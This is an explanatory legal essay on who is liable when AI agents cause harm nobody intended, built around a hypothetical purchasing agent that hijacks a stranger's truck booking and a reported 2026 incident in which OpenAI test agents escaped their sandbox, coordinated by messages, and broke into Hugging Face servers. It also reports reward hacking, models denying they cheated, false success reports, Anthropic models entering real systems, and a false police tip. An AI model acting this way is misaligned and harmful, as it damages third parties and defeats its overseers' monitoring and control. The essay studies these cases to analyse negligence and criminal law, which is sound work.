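# Liability for harms by AI agents that no human intended

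## Unintended harm and what liability law asks for

Liability is legal responsibility for harm. Whoever is liable must compensate the victim or, in criminal law, face punishment. Most liability rules depend on whether a human meant the harm, should have foreseen it, or agreed to be bound. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through many steps and acts on other systems with little human direction. The rules are harder to apply to AI agents because an agent can do damage that no developer, deployer or user wanted or ordered.

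Suppose a restaurant group uses such an agent for its purchasing. A manager asks it to get 200 kilograms of salmon to the central kitchen by Friday, for less than last month. The fish is easy to find, but every refrigerated truck is full. The agent has a web browser and the company's payment card, and a flaw in the haulier's booking site lets anyone open another customer's booking by changing a number in the web address. The agent cancels that customer's pickup, takes the slot, accepts a twelve-month haulage commitment to bring the price under the limit, and reports the task complete. The other customer is a small cheesemaker whom nobody at the restaurant group has heard of, and its $40,000 pallet of cheese spoils overnight on a warm loading dock.

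### How an agent comes to do what nobody ordered

The developers, who build the model or the agent, are an AI laboratory that trained the model and a software firm that built the purchasing product on top of it. The deployer, who puts the agent into use and gives it access, is the restaurant group. The user, who gives the agent its task, is the manager. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from a software trade group, describes much the same chain, in which one company develops a model, another integrates it into a product, and a third uses the product in its business.

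The word "agent" can confuse because in agency law it means a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that current law gives software no such standing and treats AI agents as tools, like any other computer system. Unlike chatbots, AI agents act themselves. Bad advice from a chatbot has no effect until a person follows it, whereas the cheesemaker's pickup was gone before anyone had read a word.

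This can happen without anyone intending or predicting it, partly because people give agents loosely defined goals. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, lists the ability to work from high-level goals without detailed instructions as one characteristic of an agent. The manager didn't tell the agent not to cancel strangers' bookings, because a human buyer wouldn't need to be told.

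The behaviour is also learned. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote, and Herbosch compares it to a vending machine that releases a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. A spam filter trained on examples forms its own rules for sorting mail, and its developers may never write them down. The purchasing agent likewise has no code about cancelling pickups. Learned behaviour regularly surprises experts. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 cases, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers, in which systems found solutions their makers had not expected. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often this happens, but they conclude that it is commonplace.

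The agent then chooses its steps while it runs. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a division of labour in which people keep control of the ends and the software selects the means, with negotiating prices with suppliers as one example. In a week when trucks were available, the same agent with the same instruction would probably have booked one and harmed nobody.

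Reward hacking is a pattern of unintended behaviour in which an agent scores well on the measure used to judge it without doing what its makers wanted. Developers train models by reinforcing outputs that score well, but the score is only a stand-in for the real aim. Herbosch's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that ejects dust to collect it again. If the purchasing agent's training rewarded confirmed deliveries under a price limit, a stranger's lost pickup would not have lowered its score.

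Asking a model to behave does not reliably prevent this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, describes systems that exploited bugs in scoring code yet disavowed cheating when testers asked them about it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints results from one set of METR's trials, in which a prompt produced reward hacking 80% of the time both with and without the words "Please do not cheat". Reward hacking also happens outside tests. Rogero cites an examination of real coding sessions that found severe cheating, such as false reports of success, in nearly 2% of them. The same behaviour apparently led OpenAI models to break into the model repository Hugging Face in July 2026.

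Not every unintended harm is reward hacking. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and control of their own virtual machines, then had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. One researcher told a secret to an agent that belonged to someone else, then pressed it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account. The researcher approved twice, and the agent wiped its owner's local mail setup, but the email survived on the provider's server. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the episode shows only that such harm can happen, and in this case a person approved the destructive step. Shapira and colleagues still could not settle who was at fault. The candidates they name include the requester, the owner who set no access controls, the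 makers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access, and the provider of the model.

### What a claimant or prosecutor has to prove

The wording of these rules differs between countries, and the table gives only their common core.

| Kind of liability | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | What the cheese case puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, a breach of it, harm, and a causal link between breach and harm | Breach: whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of this kind |
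| Product liability | The defendant sold a product, and a defect in it caused damage | Whether the agent is a product, and whether its conduct amounts to a defect |
| Strict liability | The defendant's activity belongs to a class that carries this liability, and it caused the harm | Whether buying fish through an agent belongs to any such class |
| Vicarious liability | Another person committed a wrong, within a relation such as employment | Whether there is any other person who did wrong |
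| Crime | A forbidden act and, for most crimes, a guilty mind | The guilty mind |
| Contract | A binding agreement, and a breach of it | Whether the restaurant group agreed to twelve months |

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. It is a tort, which is a civil wrong other than breach of contract for which the victim can sue. American courts often assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 barge case, and Herbosch applies that formula to AI. A defendant who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose the restaurant group could have required a manager's approval for any change to an existing booking, at $600 a year in staff time. Skipping the approval was negligent if the yearly chance of a $40,000 loss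 was 2%, which makes the expected loss $800, but not if the chance was 1%, which makes it $400. The cheesemaker has to prove negligence, which is difficult because even the restaurant group doesn't know *P*.

An older limit, on claims for purely economic loss, also matters here. Spoiled cheese is damage to property, but if the cheesemaker had lost only a sale, the loss would have been purely economic. Negligence law sometimes refuses to compensate such losses, and Herbosch notes that product liability consistently refuses. Many agents handle only money, bookings and data, so this limit may defeat more claims than any question about machine autonomy.

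Product liability focuses on the developer, and the claimant does not always have to show carelessness. But courts have traditionally understood products as tangible things, and an agent that its maker runs online looks rather like a service. Herbosch still expects American courts to classify AI agents as products. The cheesemaker would then have to show that the software was defective, even though it did get the salmon delivered.

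Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful they were. Whether the particular accident was foreseeable matters much less than in negligence, and the parties mostly dispute whether the activity qualifies for strict liability. The usual test is whether the activity is abnormally dangerous, and blasting is the textbook example. Purchasing by an AI agent is much less dangerous than blasting, but a court might take a different view of an agent with free access to other people's computers.

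Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong because of the relation between them. If a human buyer employed by the restaurant group had cancelled the pickup, the group would very likely have to pay, however well it had chosen and supervised that buyer. If the buyer is software, there is no wrongdoer for whose wrong the employer could answer. Herbosch considers the analogy between software and an employee misplaced for a similar reason.

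Prosecutors face a harder task, since they must usually prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Opening and cancelling a stranger's booking through a security flaw resembles unauthorised access to a computer, which is a crime in the United States and across Europe. But most crimes also require intent, knowledge or recklessness. The manager did not know what the agent was doing, and criminal law does not recognise a guilty mind in software. The manager could be criminally liable, however, if they had watched the agent do the same thing the month before and let it carry on.

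The contract claim belongs to the haulier, who wants twelve months of business. Courts generally judge agreement by outward conduct, so the restaurant group gains little by showing that nobody there privately wanted the deal. Its better defence is that the agent had no authority to make it. Competition law has the reverse difficulty. It forbids rivals to agree on prices, but pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

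### The responsibility gap

The doubts in the right-hand column might be a run of separate technical problems. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that they have a common root, and that for some acts of learning machines no person meets the conditions for being responsible at all. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
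2. Ordinary machines leave somebody in control. The manual specifies what the machine will do, so the operator answers for its normal operation and the manufacturer for departures from the specification.
3. A machine that learns as it operates changes the rules it acts by. Its maker cannot fully predict or check them, and its operator often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast or has information the operator lacks.
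4. So there is a growing class of machine acts over which nobody has enough control.
5. Nobody, therefore, is justly responsible for those acts.

Matthias's example is a lift in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The algorithm was sound and the manufacturer had implemented it correctly, but errors are part of how such a lift improves. Matthias thinks we can't realistically give up such machines, so the responsibility gap will widen.

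Premise 3 still applies to today's agents in some form, though imperfectly. Many run on models whose learned parameters, unlike the lift's, stay fixed after release. But the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could rewrite their own instruction files and memory, and the manager could not see how the purchasing agent arrived at the cheesemaker's booking, just as the manufacturer could not see the lift's reasoning.

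Premise 1 is easier to challenge. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the law has never made control over the harmful event a general condition of liability. An employer, for example, can be liable for an employee's wrong without having controlled it. Matthias also makes some concessions in footnotes. In one, Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without adequate warning of the dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point".

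Those who reject the gap mainly argue that somebody trained the model, somebody sold the product, and somebody gave it a browser and a payment card. Herbosch makes the legal version of this argument. Where nobody can oversee an agent's individual outputs, the question of care shifts to the decision to use the agent and to keep using it. Negligence law then requires only that the *category* of harm be foreseeable. The restaurant group had to foresee that a purchasing agent might make a damaging booking, but not that a haulier's website would have a flaw.

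The underlying disagreement is about what statistical knowledge is worth. Matthias argues that knowing that, say, 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not help, because it guarantees nothing about a particular lift on a particular day. Negligence law relies on this kind of fact. *P* in the formula is a frequency, and a defendant can be at fault for running a risk without knowing where the harm will occur. On this point the reply seems right about tort, but it applies poorly to criminal law, because someone who decides to deploy software seldom intends to break into anything.

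Even in tort, the strength of the reply depends on how broadly a court describes the category of harm. Anyone can foresee that a purchasing agent may make a bad purchase, but the risk that it may get into a stranger's account was perhaps not foreseeable until people began to document such behaviour. *AI Agents & Liability*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, argues that existing technical research can be turned into explicit categories of foreseeable harm. Every published case of reward hacking also makes surprise a weaker excuse. Herbosch's confidence, however, rests on current systems being limited to specific tasks with readily identifiable harms. That describes a tool that reads medical scans better than it describes a general-purpose agent with a browser. Herbosch concedes that greater autonomy could make even the category of harm unpredictable.

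If someone always made a relevant choice, the remaining tasks are to prove who did what and to divide the damages. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, distinguishes this "problem of many hands" from a true gap in responsibility. Its example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, but it was difficult to work out how responsible each one was.

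The cheesemaker is worse off in practice than that comparison suggests, because the logs belong to other companies and the cheesemaker may never learn that an agent was involved. Interface adds that deployers often end up with the legal burden because they have less bargaining power than the companies upstream. Drawing on British law on self-driving vehicles, it proposes sorting agents into five levels of autonomy. Liability would stay largely with the user at the lowest levels and move towards developers as the user loses control. Mukherjee and Chang doubt that causes can be traced at all once human and machine contributions are entangled, and would have tort law use strict or no-fault schemes instead. If they are right, the difference between a gap and a problem of proof matters less in practice, since a victim who can never prove the case doesn't benefit from the existence of a responsible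 person.

Everyone may also have been careful. The laboratory tested its model, the software firm warned its customers, the restaurant group restricted the agent sensibly, and the cheese spoiled anyway. Under negligence law, the cheesemaker then bears the loss. Defenders of existing law can answer that the losses from blameless accidents have always fallen on somebody, and that insurance exists for them. Matthias also mentions insurance as a way for society to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. People still dispute whether that is good enough when a business chose to run the risk and a stranger bore the loss.

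## The Hugging Face intrusion: negligence and foreseeability

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody there had told the agents to access Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was in roughly the cheesemaker's position. OpenAI has since published an unusually detailed account of its own mistakes, so a negligence claim by Hugging Face, though hypothetical, can be analysed using real facts. The claim is simpler than the cheese case in one respect, because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

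### What happened

In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Both ran with reduced safeguards. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the usual protections off to measure the most the models could do.

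The agents got past their isolation, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold the test's solutions. They rarely gave up on a task, even a hopeless one. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

The break-in was reward hacking, but it added nothing to the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer through simpler cheating. Some had read that ExploitGym also checks how a model found its answer, so they kept looking for something that would satisfy the check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

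The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses.

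Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its own detection system, and its staff contained it without knowing whose agents they were dealing with. They reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. The cost of that work makes up most of the damages Hugging Face could seek from OpenAI.

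OpenAI had more warning than its victim did. The table combines the dates OpenAI gave, the June alert that Axios found in OpenAI's technical report, and the account of mid-July in Fortune (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw both |
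| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided not to stop the test |
| 4 to 8 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests; the leaders in charge did not know about the messages |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents got into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
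| 19 to 21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made its role public |

OpenAI then locked away the research model, paused some training and tightened the isolation of its tests. It also began requiring automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in tests of its more capable systems. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that a severe alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena, and a lawsuit, *LASST v. OpenAI*, followed.

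### The other laboratories

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models in these runs had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic and an outside testing firm had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the test machines were online even though the models had been told the machines were offline. The models therefore did not need to break out of the test environment to reach those systems.

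In the most serious case, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. In another case, a model published harmful code that 15 unrelated systems downloaded and ran, including one at a security company that was not its target. A third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Axios reports, in a single line, that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

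In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had asked the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips about the murder. The model filled it in, posing as someone who had seen a person "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police had flagged the tip as spam and never investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they were angrier that Anthropic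 took two months to tell them than about the tip itself. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### Duty, and a loss that may not count

Hugging Face would first have to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. According to an article in Lawfare, the general American rule is that a company must take reasonable care not to harm other people's persons or property, and owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A company that tests hacking software foreseeably puts the owners of internet-connected computers at risk. But the duty concerns harm to persons or property, and nobody was hurt and Hugging Face's hardware still works. Its loss consists largely of staff time and specialists' fees, which a court may well consider purely economic.

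In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan thinks the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss leaves a "remedial black hole" for AI. The rule exists to stop one careless act from producing endless claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender that lost money relying on a careless audit, because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. In 1927, the US Supreme Court had similarly rejected a claim by a company that lost the use of a ship it had hired after a dry dock damaged the propeller. One of Ramakrishnan's examples is very close to the Hugging Face case. A malfunctioning model repeatedly enters a company's database and destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently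 gives the company no remedy.

In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim for trespass to goods against a former employee who had sent mass emails to its staff, because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their working. Hugging Face has better facts than Intel did, since it had to rebuild machines and can argue that a server under an intruder's full control is impaired in any sense that matters to its owner. But trespass to goods generally requires an intentional interference, and here no human intended one. Hacking statutes raise the same difficulty. English law has a similar gap. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026), a post from a barristers' chambers, mentions a 2026 ruling that held Saudi Arabia liable in trespass for deliberately putting spyware on a critic's phones, but identifies no case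 about an unintentional intrusion.

OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer. If the customer terms forbid unauthorised access, Hugging Face might have a contract claim that does not require proof of negligence. But such terms often cap damages too, and the next victim may have no contract with the laboratory.

Ramakrishnan proposes a new and fairly narrow duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did it. A general duty to avoid causing economic loss would go much too far. In Ramakrishnan's example, a stock trader's parrot escapes and squawks about the markets, and nobody thinks the trader should compensate people who invest on its advice. An agent that hacks or defrauds is different, partly because its developer made it and partly because the large developers have promised governments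 to guard against such behaviour.

This has some precedent. In 2023 New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who committed the fraud, even though the loss was purely financial, because the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a risk. OpenAI's position after late May looks similar. But a court would have to extend the proposed duty, which concerns agents that developers release, to a model that escaped during an internal test, and courts have not yet adopted that duty even for released agents.

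### Breach and the Hand formula

The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if the courts see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs who establish the duty would still have to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

The standard test for negligence is the formula used in the cheese case, which requires a precaution when its burden (*B*) is less than the probability of harm (*P*) times the size of the harm (*L*). It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on these three quantities. *P* and *L* are estimates that a reasonable person would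 have made beforehand, so foreseeability is already part of the calculation.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that running its monitors on the hacking tests would have cost OpenAI $2 million in computing and delay, and that a serious escape would cost outsiders $50 million. The precaution is then worth taking once the chance of an escape exceeds 2/50, or 4%.

- In April, a reasonable laboratory might have put the chance at 0.5%. The expected loss is $250,000, and leaving the monitors off is not negligent.
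- After late May, when staff had seen agents on the internet without permission, the estimate might be 10%. The expected loss is $5 million, and leaving them off is negligent.

Strictly, a court should count only the part of the risk that the precaution would remove. In the second case, monitors that catch 70% of escapes save $3.5 million and are still worth their cost, but monitors that catch 30% save $1.5 million and are not. Hugging Face would therefore need evidence of both the danger and how well the monitoring worked.

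OpenAI would answer that *B* is larger than it looks, because hacking tests show what safeguards a model needs before release, and a precaution that slows them down also burdens the public. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because negligence can account for such benefits. The argument is reasonable when deciding whether to run these tests, but it gives little reason to leave one running after an alert.

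Hugging Face would also cite OpenAI's own statements as evidence. OpenAI conceded in its public summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, as quoted by Axios, uses "could" instead of "should", which admits only that an earlier response was possible. Even "should" would not by itself prove negligence, since a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use later safety improvements, such as OpenAI's new safeguards, to prove negligence, because that would discourage defendants from making them.

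The leaders handling the July outage had not heard about the agents' messages, but that does not help OpenAI much either. The law usually treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in doing their jobs, and failing to pass on a warning can itself be careless.

Anthropic's incidents involved less impressive hacking, but the breach of duty looks easier to prove. Anthropic lists checking every internet connection before the test among the measures that could have prevented them. That check would have been a small burden, so even a small *P* would have been enough to require it. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. This may reassure people who worry about rogue AI, but an operational failure would help a plaintiff prove negligence.

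### Would care have made a difference?

Hugging Face must also prove causation, meaning that the break-in would not have happened if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. OpenAI has supplied much of the evidence. It says the monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

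A defence lawyer would reply that OpenAI used what it learned from its own investigation to improve its monitoring, so the August system may be better than anything available in early July. The lawyer would add that an alert achieves nothing unless somebody acts on it, and that the staff who received one in June let the test continue. But if reasonable care required acting on the alert, this second argument only replaces one careless omission with another.

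The agents also relied on unknown flaws in another company's software and in Hugging Face's own systems. This doesn't defeat the claim, because an injury can have several legal causes. But an American court would normally reduce the award if Hugging Face had been careless about its security. Herbosch compares causal uncertainty about AI to medical malpractice, where it is often unclear whether proper treatment would have saved the patient. Courts have found ways to handle that uncertainty, and Herbosch sees no reason they couldn't extend them to AI.

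Most victims will not have the defendant's logs or a published post-mortem. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that victims may not need this evidence: "Courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". Lior argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan similarly proposes that a plaintiff should get to a jury without further proof of carelessness after showing that a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by doing what would be a crime if a human did it.

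An agent under test that enters a stranger's servers suggests negligence, much as a car running a red light does. The inference is weaker if the agent got in through a flaw nobody knew about, because that may happen to careful laboratories too. It would be stronger against Anthropic, whose test machines were simply connected to the internet.

### The path of the harm or the kind of harm

OpenAI's best defence is that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. Agents working on separate tasks had begun leaving one another messages, pooled their discoveries, found a series of unknown flaws and ended up at a company that had nothing to do with the test. Described this way, the intrusion sounds like a freak accident. Hugging Face would describe the same events as a hacking program that escaped and hacked somebody, which sounds almost inevitable.

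Courts mostly agree in principle that the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but not the exact way it came about. The classic British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion that nobody would have predicted burned him badly. He won because burns are an expected result of leaving a lamp unattended. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but the cover reacted with the heat and the liquid erupted shortly afterwards, which nobody at the time knew could happen. The burned worker lost. Both claimants were burned by something known to be dangerous, but the courts differed over how finely to distinguish one way of being burned from another.

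In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) expects the same contest over AI agents, with plaintiffs describing the risk in general terms and defendants insisting on the particular chain of events. Abungu argues that courts should ask about broad categories of risk. For example, they should treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse, whatever the details.

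Abungu proposes this change because developers choose to build systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. They give up interpretability and direct control in exchange for performance, which Abungu calls "abstraction choices". Abungu argues that letting them escape liability because of unpredictability they engineered would be unfair. The change would apply mainly at the duty stage. Judges usually decide whether a duty exists, so a narrow view of foreseeability there can end a case before a jury hears it. Whether the developer breached the duty, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm, would still depend on the facts of each case, which would limit liability.

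Herbosch also looks to the category of harm but sees less need for reform, arguing that AI resembles traditional products in most respects and that scholars who call for new regimes overrate how exceptional it is. The disagreement with Abungu is fairly small. Herbosch trusts courts to ask the right question under existing law, while Abungu worries that courts in some American states will ask the wrong one too early.

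The argument from abstraction choices is strongest when the developer had a real alternative. Nobody knows how to build a model that is as capable as OpenAI's and predictable in every action, so for models this capable the choice is largely whether to build them at all. Blaming developers for that choice comes close to strict liability. The argument hardly depends on that choice in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI also chose which safeguards to leave off. However, Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, so Hugging Face could use the reasoning but could not bring a claim under the proposed rule.

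A sensible description of the harm would be unauthorised access to outsiders' computers by a model undergoing a hacking test. This is much narrower than "AI may cause damage" and leaves out the messages and the unknown flaws. OpenAI would find it hard to call such access unforeseeable, because preventing it was a large part of the reason for the sandbox.

The UK Human Rights Blog, which is less critical of OpenAI, accepts that foreseeability concerns the type of harm. It suggests that a first escape may not have been negligent if the flaw was not reasonably evident, but that later escapes may be. That seems right about first escapes, but by OpenAI's own dates, its agents had first reached the internet in May, and the company restarted the tests in July after an outage the agents had caused.

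### What the next defendant should foresee

Each published incident raises the probability of harm (*P*) that a reasonable company should assume, but only for the kind of event it reveals. In April 2026, Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reported that a model had escaped a sandbox after a researcher told it to try. Laboratories then knew that a model could escape when asked. The Hugging Face intrusion gave public notice that agents might escape without being asked and attack a third party to improve a test score. Since 21 July, laboratories that run hacking tests cannot plausibly claim that such an attack is unforeseeable.

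Anthropic's July disclosure added a more ordinary warning to check that offline tests are actually offline. It also showed that a lack of reports from outsiders is poor evidence of safety, because victims may not notice anything. The false police tip showed that the risk extends to smaller models that haven't been given a hacking task. Any list of forbidden actions will have gaps, and a company that gives a model access to live websites should expect the model to find some of those gaps.

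For businesses that only use agents, the most relevant incident may be one from Australia. Axios reports that a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and that it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The facts are close to those of the cheese case, where the booking was for a truck. After this incident, a restaurant group's lawyer would find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to cancel a stranger's booking. But negligence depends on what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would know, and a restaurant manager does not have to read AI laboratories' incident reports. The firm that sold the purchasing agent probably should read them, and should warn its customers.

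Published incidents also change what counts as normal care. Calo notes that norms for AI safety are still emerging. As more laboratories monitor their tests, a laboratory that leaves its monitors off will find that choice harder to defend. Courts can also require a precaution that most of the industry has not yet adopted. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, although most tugs had none.

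Ramakrishnan stresses that if knowledge makes a company liable, the company has a reason not to investigate. Anthropic searched and found evidence against itself that two of the victims did not know existed. A laboratory that had not searched would have had nothing to disclose and quite possibly no claims to face. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is not enough and that governments or independent experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

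### When everyone was careful

Now suppose that OpenAI had run the monitors, acted on the May warning and tested the sandbox thoroughly, but the agents had still escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. Continuing with the invented numbers, say that a 0.5% chance of escape remains in each round of tests, and that the only further precaution is a separate, fully disconnected facility at $5 million a round. The expected loss is $250,000 a round, so the Hand formula doesn't require the facility. About once in 200 rounds, an outsider suffers a $50 million loss and has no negligence claim.

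In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The UK Human Rights Blog sees a case for broader strict liability, which bills such as the CLAIM Act would create by statute. It doubts that English courts will create such liability themselves, because most incidents so far could support a negligence claim. That is probably true of incidents in which staff overlooked warnings or left a test machine online. As laboratories correct those mistakes, a larger share of the remaining break-ins will be ones that reasonable care would not have prevented, and the owners of the breached servers will have to pay for them.

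## Hacking without a guilty mind: the AI Agent Accountability Act

In the United States, breaking into somebody else's server is a crime and may also be a tort. Prosecutors had charged nobody over the Hugging Face intrusion by 13 October 2026, when Mills (2026) reviewed the law in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*. By contrast, the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) has no doubt that a human who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime.

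In an ordinary burglary, the burglar both commits the forbidden act and has the guilty mind. At Hugging Face, software carried out the act, while the people who had started the software intended a contained test. A prosecutor can't convict an engineer by showing how persistently the agent worked at getting in, because some human must have had the state of mind that the offence requires.

### Access has to be intentional

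The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. It covers practically every computer on the internet, and it assumes that a human intended the break-in, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, points out. The offences most relevant to AI agents have these mental elements:

| Offence | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the result |
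|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation | None |
| (a)(4): fraud | "knowingly" accessing a computer without authorisation | "intent to defraud" |
| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code | "knowingly" causing the transmission | "intentionally" causing damage |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation | "recklessly" causing damage |
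| (a)(5)(C): damage and loss | "intentionally" accessing a computer without authorisation | None |

The provision on reckless damage looks like the best fit, but it requires a prosecutor to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the victim's computer. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, argue that a prosecutor could use the provision against a company that gives a capable model hacking tasks, turns off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. But turning off the safeguards on one's own model is not accessing Hugging Face's computers. The provision on damage and loss also requires intentional access, though it requires no particular state of mind about the damage.

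Justice Department policy makes a charge even harder to bring. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors need evidence that the defendant knew at the time why the access was unauthorised. OpenAI's engineers did not know any access was taking place. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for these hacks under the current statute.

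Cohen and colleagues rely partly on *United States v. Morris* (1991). In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers through security flaws. It spread faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the government had to prove only that he intended the access, not the damage. That rule would help a prosecutor whose defendant meant to get in but did more harm than planned. But Morris built his program to enter other people's computers. If he had been studying it on an isolated network and it had escaped through a flaw he didn't know about, he would have been in something like OpenAI's position, and the case against him would have been much weaker.

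Their other main precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same limit. The court let a car owner's claim go ahead after a remote software update caused unintended damage, but the manufacturer had meant to send the update to the car.

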